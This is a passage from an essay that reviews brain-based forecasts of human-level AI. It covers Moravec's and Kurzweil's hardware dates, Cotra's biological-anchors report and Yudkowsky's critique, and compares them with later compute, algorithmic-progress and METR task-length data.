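| Thousand | 9 years | 17 years | 25 years | 28 years |
| Million | 17 years | 33 years | 50 years | 57 years |
| Billion | 26 years | 50 years | 75 years | 85 years |

Kurzweil was right that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the error. But at realistic growth rates, a million-fold error adds a delay of a generation or two, which is a lot for a forecast that originally spanned twenty years.

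His reply also works only if the growth continues long enough to make up for the error. GATE's default ceiling for ordinary silicon chips is 10²³ operations per year per dollar, compared with 10¹⁸ for the chips of 2025. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement, though the true limit could be a hundred times higher or lower. On those numbers, cheaper silicon could never make up for a billion-fold error. Someone would have to invent a different kind of computer or spend far more money.

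### Running a mind and finding one

All of these dates are for hardware that could run a program as capable as a brain, but nobody had such a program. In 1976 McCarthy had already raised the possibility that even a billion times more computing power would not be enough with the ideas then available. Kurzweil allowed about a decade for the software after hardware matched the brain, and expected it to come largely from scanning brains and copying their organisation.

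Moravec thought that software would follow hardware fairly closely. In *Ripples and Puddles* he granted that it was plausible that computers were already fast enough for reasoning and lacked only ideas, but he called the same claim "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data per second. His best example of faster hardware improving performance was chess. Over forty years, programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they examined. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a program can use extra speed directly to look further ahead, and there was no equally simple way to use it to understand a sentence.

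Moravec also saw in 1998 that learning might need much more powerful computers than acting. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would process large training sets and copy the results into many robots. AI companies now work in roughly this way. But he based his date for human-level AI on the power of the robot's own computer, and did not estimate the total computation needed for training.

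### Biological anchors

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to supply the missing estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She described its numbers as "very much in flux" when she released it. She asked when a project could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, divides the question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it.

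For the first part, Cotra used six "anchors", each a different guess about which biological quantity the training would resemble. The simplest is a human lifetime. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by that age. Her median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have meant that projects the size of AlphaStar, a program that played StarCraft, were likely to produce transformative AI, and they hadn't.

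Three other anchors start from the brain's speed. They assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain for each second's worth of experience, and give it the number of parameters that is typical for a network of that speed. Trends in machine learning then suggest how many training examples it needs. The total is

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

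Cotra called seconds per example the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. She considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
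| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. In the three horizon anchors, a brain figure that is ten times too high makes the training estimate more than ten times too high, because a network that does more computation per second also has more parameters and so needs more training examples.

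Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median.

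David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach of mixing anchors, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and a careful estimate of the retina's operations doesn't help with the other two.

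He compared computation to energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so matching the brain's operations per second is no more informative.

The analogy with watts goes too far, because by 2021 there was good evidence that training the same kind of network with more computation made it predictably better, and nobody had found anything similar for watts as such. But this evidence shows only that computation matters, not that the brain's figure is the right amount, which was Yudkowsky's main complaint.

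He also argued that such estimates err in a predictable direction. People rarely forget how to do something efficiently, so the computing power needed for human-level AI can only fall, possibly through methods nobody has thought of yet. He doubted that halving the requirement every few years could represent this. If it could, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a program that played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

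Defenders of the report could accept much of this. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI might arrive, since someone could find a cheaper method sooner. Cotra expected her forecasting model to be too optimistic about the near future, when regulation and other obstacles could intervene, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other methods. This is a fair reply if the brute-force method works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that scaling up the language models of the time would stop improving them not far beyond GPT-3.

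Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median of 2050 because it matched the writer Charles Platt's joke that AI forecasts always put success thirty years away. A forecast can fit this pattern and still be roughly right. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the technology for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 looks much more reasonable in 2026 than it did to most people in 1993.

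### Why 2050 now looks late

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast against nearly six years of data. Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that bigger training runs would drive progress and with roughly predicting the growth in spending and the fall in prices. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement, which was about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% in Cotra's model.

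Cotra relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought that a narrow, well-defined task would show unusually fast progress. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

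The combined effect of money, hardware and algorithms is called effective compute. By Alexander's account, forecasters had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so reaching a requirement of 10³⁵ means crossing twelve orders of magnitude:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, but 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 or 2032. In 2025 John Crox did a fuller calculation, putting Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that doesn't confirm the model, especially since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth.

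The choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by only 2.9 years. By that measure, Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein was too cautious. But Kurzweil relied on cheaper hardware, while most of the recent growth came from larger budgets and better algorithms, and budgets can't keep multiplying for decades.

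Alexander also judges that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than the report's median estimate, and his Go example challenged the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

### The brain figure in an economic model

Forecasters still use brain figures, though less often to set a date directly. GATE simulates how AI automation could affect the world economy. By default, it assumes that automating every task requires 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP of training, a rough central value from Cotra's report. It also needs an estimate of the computation required to *run* an AI worker. For the hardest tasks, it starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 3 × 10²² operations a year, and raises this to 10²⁴ on the grounds that the brain is very efficient.

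The number of AI workers is the available computation divided by that requirement. GATE assumes that 10²⁸ operations were available for running AI in 2025. If AI could already have done the hardest tasks, that would have supported

10²⁸ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10,000 workers,

in a world with 3.6 billion human ones. With Carlsmith's figure unadjusted it would have been about 330,000. GATE treats the requirement as uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, so the number could be anywhere from 100 to a million.

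Errors matter more here than in Kurzweil's calculation. An estimate of the brain's speed that is a thousand times too high delays the predicted hardware date by a decade or two, but it makes the predicted AI workforce a thousand times too small. It would also inflate the estimated training requirement, since Cotra's anchors use the brain's speed.

### The forecasts against the record

The table sets the hardware forecasts beside what happened. The figures for cheap machines count only the graphics processors, at 2009 or 2025 prices.

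| Brain figure, operations per second | Forecast | Largest machines reached it | Cost on cheap machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec, 1976: $1 million by about 1986 | By 1998 | Under $500 in 2009 |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1980s: $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Early 2000s | About $2,500 in 2009 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, late 1990s: $1,000 by about 2030 | 2005 | About $2,000 in 2025 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 1999: supercomputer by 2010, $1,000 by 2019 | 2013 | About $400,000 in 2025 |

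Moravec's first date was far too early, and his next was at least a decade too late because he hadn't foreseen cheap graphics processors. A writer for the Foresight Institute made the same mistake, expecting a $1,000 machine on Moravec's scale in about 2020, but found in 2009 that $500 already bought a couple of trillion operations per second. Moravec's last forecast is nearly on schedule. Kurzweil's date for supercomputers was off by only three years, but in 2025 a $1,000 computer was still 400 times too slow to meet his forecast. If the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every 20 months, a fast enough computer would arrive around 2040.

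Human-level AI did not appear when the largest machines passed these figures. In 2004, several supercomputers were already above 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec was then working with warehouse vehicles that steered by sight on about a billion operations per second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. This refutes the idea that human-level AI arrives automatically once the hardware is fast enough. The estimate that 10¹³ is enough could still be right, because nobody had a suitable program to run and the supercomputers were being used for other work.

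The evaluation group METR measures an AI model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The tasks are mostly software tasks, many with answers a computer can check, so they cover only part of what a brain does. Even so, Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks far better than the hardware forecast he based it on.

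That combination makes it hard to use the record as a test of his brain figure. Instead of waiting for the $1,000 machine, AI companies spent billions on data centres and spread the cost over millions of users, which neither he nor Moravec had built into his dates. A bad brain figure can therefore lead to a good date, and vice versa. Carlsmith's whole range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, corresponds to only 22 years of hardware progress at a doubling every 20 months, so a forecast that lands within a decade of the truth is weak evidence about which end of the range is right.

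The computation that working systems use is more informative. A network with a trillion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each word fragment it produces. At 50 fragments per second, that is

2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

A model may work on several lines of thought at once, which multiplies the total computation. But if the models METR tested are anywhere near this size, about 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a lot of skilled office work. That fits Carlsmith's estimate and counts against the much higher ones, at least for tasks of this kind. It doesn't show how much computation a brain uses, or how little a better program would need.

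Training gives a similar check on Cotra's anchors. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, according to GATE, or 50 times what a brain performs by age 32 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it did not transform the economy. The unadjusted lifetime figure was too low for the methods of the time. At the other end, Colossus 2 running at peak speed for 90 days would perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that is worth

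2.3 × 10²⁸ × 3⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10³¹ operations

with 2020 methods. This is a generous allowance for any model in use in late 2026, and it is still six times below Cotra's median for short horizons and almost 2,000 times below her median for medium ones. Yet 27 hours is about 100,000 seconds, well inside her medium range. METR's task lengths and Cotra's horizons are different quantities, since a model can learn from short examples and then work for a long time. Apparently models can learn to do day-long tasks without needing day-long training examples, which would make her medium and long anchors too high for this kind of work.
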